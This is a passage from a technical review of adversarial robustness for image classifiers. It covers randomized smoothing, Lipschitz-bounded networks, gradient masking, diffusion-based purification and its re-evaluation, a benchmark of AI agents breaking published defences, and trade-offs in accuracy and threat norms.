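In a simplified example, inputs from both classes look like the same random cloud in almost every direction. Along one hidden direction, the classes form separate, alternating bands, whose widths and positions are chosen so that simple averages, such as the mean and the variance, are the same for both classes. A classifier given this direction can identify the class from the band, and a small change can't move an input from one band to another. Each input also has an extra coordinate that is slightly positive for one class and slightly negative for the other. An ordinary learner uses this coordinate and makes no errors, but an attacker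 can easily reverse its sign.

In high dimensions, there are exponentially many nearly independent directions to search. The theorem covers learners that get all their information from averages over the data, each known only to limited precision. An average gives almost no information about the hidden direction unless the learner has nearly guessed it already, so the search takes exponentially many averages. Extra examples don't help, because the proof already assumes the learner can average over the whole distribution. The theorem largely applies to training by gradient descent, since each step follows an average of gradients. It may not cover an algorithm that uses exact relations between individual examples.

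There is no evidence that the classes of photographs are hidden this thoroughly. Adversarial training finds partly robust patterns in photographs with ordinary gradient methods, and its results have improved steadily. But further gains are starting to require very large amounts of computation. Photographs could pose a milder form of the same difficulty, or a better training method might need far less computation.

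## Defences that do not depend on more data

Because adversarial training needs ever more images and computation for smaller gains, many researchers have tried other defences. Some average a classifier's answers over random noise, some limit how much its output can change when the input changes slightly, and some clean the input before classifying it. The first two methods come with a proof, for each prediction, that small enough changes to the input won't alter it. Cleaning has done much worse under careful attack than its first results suggested, and it comes with no such proof.

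### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one that takes a vote. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier's answer for an image x is the label that f gives most often to copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If f gives that label with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then no change to x shorter than

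R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ2 norm can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, for example 1.28 when p is 90%.

The formula works because an attacker who moves x also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies that f assigns to each label can't change much. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move. That plane lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, and the label keeps its majority until x reaches it.

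Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger, fresh batch and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Work out a lower limit for p that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence.
4. If this limit is above ½, return the label and R. Otherwise, decline to answer.

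Suppose σ is 0.25 and f labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "horse". The lower limit for p is then about 0.89, Φ⁻¹(0.89) is 1.23, and R is about 0.31. If f had labelled all 10,000 copies "horse", R would have been 0.80, and ten times as many unanimous copies would raise it only to 0.95. The method can therefore certify the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but not the customary ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows ℓ2 distances of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. Certifying that distance at the same σ would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label. More noise would increase the radius but hide more of the picture.

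Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so designers either train f on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. Diffusion models work well as denoisers because they learn to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) trace in *NADD* how they replaced earlier denoisers. The diffusion model estimates the clean image behind each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the estimate. The formula still holds because f can be any classifier, including a denoiser and a classifier combined. A better denoiser can only raise p and so extend the radius.

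Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that such certified guarantees require heavy computation, with thousands of samples per input, and cover only small ℓ2 changes. According to Huang and colleagues, certified methods that avoid the extra computation often resist real attacks less well than adversarially trained networks do.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A proof doesn't need random samples if the network's output can't change quickly. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input a distance r never moves the list of class scores by more than L × r. An attacker can lower the leading score and raise a rival at the same time, which reduces the lead by at most √2 × L × r. A prediction with a lead of m is therefore safe against every change shorter than

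m / (√2 × L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.3, this distance is 0.21.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually far too high. If three layers can each double a difference, the product is L = 8, even if the layers stretch different directions and the whole network never increases a difference eightfold. Designers therefore keep every layer's constant close to 1 during training, which restricts what the network can learn.

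Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, applied this approach to a relative of the vision transformer. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so their network, LipShiFT, instead shifts some channels to neighbouring positions. They also removed a normalisation step that divides by a standard deviation, because its output can change sharply when the standard deviation is close to zero. The table compares LipShiFT with earlier networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 36/255 (about 0.14).

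| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT (transformer) | No | 75.1% | 33.1% | 9.1% |
| LipShiFT | No | 71.8% | 63.2% | 34.1% |
| LipShiFT | Yes | 73.6% | 65.2% | 35.8% |
| SLL (residual network) | No | 73.3% | 65.8% | 36.5% |
| LiResNet (residual network) | Yes | 82.1% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
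| CHORD LiResNet | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 50.1% |

More data helps here too, but synthetic images added only about two points to LipShiFT. The two LiResNets both used synthetic images and have the same number of parameters, yet their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 differ by eight points. LipShiFT misclassifies more than a quarter of unaltered CIFAR-10 images with or without the extra images, so the limit on its sensitivity seems to reduce its accuracy more than a lack of data does. The certified distance is less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget.

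A certificate can also be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Most published defences have no proof of robustness, only evidence that known attacks failed. But some attacks fail only because the defence has made the gradients unreliable, a problem called gradient masking.

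Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying the image. Tiny changes to a pixel then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. In Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model, rounding undoes the attack because every value starts far from the threshold. In a photograph, many pixels lie close to a rounding threshold, and an attacker can still push them across it. The attacker finds which way to push by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding. Random steps in a defence can also hide the gradient, because it then differs from one run to the next, but the attacker can average it over many runs.

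Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used remedies like these in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). By Talluri's count, they broke seven defences from a single conference. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues report that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The designers had usually not tested their defences against an adaptive attack, which is built with knowledge of the defence.

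AutoAttack detects many such failures, but not all. Talluri cites an attack that produced lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Even adversarial training with TRADES can mask gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates.

The problem recurred in 2025. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to each image, passed it through a frozen diffusion model, and trained only a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Without adversarial training, they reported accuracies of 46% and 56% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for two versions. When Huang and colleagues attacked the 46% version using gradients averaged over the random noise, its accuracy fell to 17.3%.

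The original results already gave reason to doubt the AutoAttack score. The same version scored 33.4% under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, and the score under the full set should not be higher than the score under any one attack. Still, when Huang and colleagues fixed the noise, a linear classifier built on a diffusion model's features resisted small changes better than an ordinary network, though it needed adversarial training to compete when larger changes were allowed.

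### Purifying images with diffusion models

Purification tries to remove the attack before the image reaches the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known version. It mixes the image x with Gaussian noise g,

x′ = √a × x + √(1 − a) × g,

where a is between 0 and 1. The noise is meant to swamp the attacker's small change. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, with a little fresh randomness at each, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. If a is too close to 1, the attack survives. If it is too small, so little of the picture remains that the model may turn a cat into a dog.

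Unlike smoothing, DiffPure classifies a single purified copy of the input and offers no proof of robustness. Its designers reported that it was more accurate under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, than under AutoAttack, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. But AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack could hardly have been higher.

The randomness inflated DiffPure's scores because most tests purified each finished adversarial image only once. Suppose an image fools the classifier after 30% of purifications. A single test counts it as robust 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it ten times fails only 2.8% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer*.

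Poor gradients inflated the scores further. Computing the exact gradient through so many steps takes a lot of memory, and averaging it over many random runs adds time. Earlier researchers had averaged over few runs or used approximations, and Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the existing programs for computing the gradient exactly. Correcting these faults lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.1% to 48.1%, even with one purification per image.

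They then tested several purifications per image. In the table, "all copies" means that an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels every purified copy correctly, and "majority" means that a majority vote over the copies decides the prediction. The network is a WRN-70-16 and the budget is 8/255, except in the last column.

| Purifier | Earlier figure | All copies | Majority | Majority, low-frequency attack |
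|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.9% | 17.2% | 39.5% | 3.1% |
| GDMP | 31.1% | 7.0% | 16.8% | 0.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.3% | 4.3% | 27.7% | not tested |

The earlier figures for DiffPure and GDMP come from tests by Wang and colleagues that already required ten copies of each image to be classified correctly, so correcting the gradients accounts for most of the drop. The earlier figure for MimicDiffusion comes from its designers. MimicDiffusion builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, and the designers' test missed the gradient that runs through this guidance. Each result is based on 256 images, so the sampling error is up to three percentage points.

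The low-frequency attack in the last column spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which purification removes less easily than changes to single pixels. The attack limits how far the altered picture can be from the original on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, rather than using ε, so its results aren't comparable with the others. They do show that voting gives little protection against changes of a different kind. Adversarial training didn't help either, as DiffPure with an adversarially trained network kept only 0.8%.

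Kassis and colleagues also prove that a gradient attack on the whole system steers the diffusion model, which is a neural network and can be misled. This undermines the argument that purified images must resemble natural ones, although the proof doesn't establish how large a change the attacker needs. Other papers also cast doubt on that argument. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know the random draws in advance and concluded that purifiers evade attacks through randomness but cannot remove them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths out the perturbation.

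A 2026 purifier by Nguyen and colleagues adds much more noise than usual, then pulls the result back to a ring-shaped region around the input, close enough to preserve the picture but far enough away to remove the attack. They report 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, at about one second per image, compared with 47 seconds for the previous best purifier. They say this also beats the record for adversarial training, but Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B reaches 56.4% at the same ε. The new method also labels only one purified copy of each image, so its score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

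*TARO* (2026) tests purifiers against the low-frequency attack. It confirms that two standard ones drop to 0.0% and reports that its own method remains substantially more robust. However, the test averaged each gradient over 20 random runs, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 for this attack on CIFAR-10, so a stronger test could lower the result.

Simpler clean-up methods fail more clearly when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that view web-shop pages containing adversarial images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be chance. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that compression is easy to attack because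 it leaves an image almost unchanged, so an attacker can ignore it when calculating the gradient. This shortcut works much less well on diffusion purifiers because they alter even clean images considerably.

### AI agents that break defences

Attacking a new defence properly has taken expert work, which helps explain why weak defences get published. AI agents could make such tests routine. Carlini and colleagues measured how often language models can break image defences on their own, given the paper and its code. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences and selected 211 with public code, but most of the code no longer ran. The benchmark has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as clear exercises for a course.

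| AI system | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many research defences. These figures date from 2025. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so current agents would probably break more.

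A defence that survived this test may still be weak, since human researchers had already broken several of the defences in the benchmark. Giving the agents the published attack paper barely improved their results, which suggests that they struggled more with untidy research code than with finding an idea for an attack. A successful attack also doesn't conclusively show that a method fails, because some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned.

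### The cost in standard accuracy

Adversarial training has survived such tests better than most alternatives, but it makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. Papers on robust networks seldom show how much less, because they rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary network for comparison. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

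| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same design | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.9 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −14.0 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images, because the ordinary model may also be larger or have a better design. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but only about half of the robust models have an exact match, including ten on CIFAR-100. This comparison may even understate the loss of accuracy, since some robust models had extra training data and the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe.

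Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models with the ℓ∞ budget, the one closest in accuracy to the best ordinary model combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and trails by 4.3 percentage points. A more recent transformer by Wu and colleagues reaches 95.76%, which is 3.7 points behind. The gap remains much larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have more classes.

### Attacks with a different norm

Adversarial training also protects a network mainly against the kind of change used in training. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value in an image by 0.5, which is 16 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Spread evenly over a whole CIFAR-10 image, the same budget allows a change of only about 2/255 per value. Training against either budget therefore leaves out some changes that the other allows.

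Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks that limit the total change to an input, which tend to alter a few numbers a lot. When they also capped the change to each number at 32/255 or less, the attacks typically kept 97% of their success on ordinary networks. The cap's effect varied much more among adversarially trained networks.

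Huang and colleagues tested networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks under both norms. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2.0 for ImageNet.

| Network | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | None | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 50 million | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | None | 49.4% | 40.0% |
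| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 4 million | 54.3% | 43.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | None | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 4 million | 54.9% | 50.8% |

Much of the robustness carries over to attacks under a norm the network did not train on, and so does some of the benefit of extra data. But synthetic images raised the ImageNet transformer's accuracy by three points under ℓ∞ attacks and lowered it by more than two under ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the largest network beat the WRN-28-10 only under the norm it had trained on. The 20 networks in *VanillaBench* that trained against ℓ2 attacks average 76.4% accuracy under those attacks, higher than any network in the table, although many of the 20 are years older.

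Defences do worse when the attacker can choose among many kinds of change. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the researchers counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved. That result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below the average over several kinds of attack.
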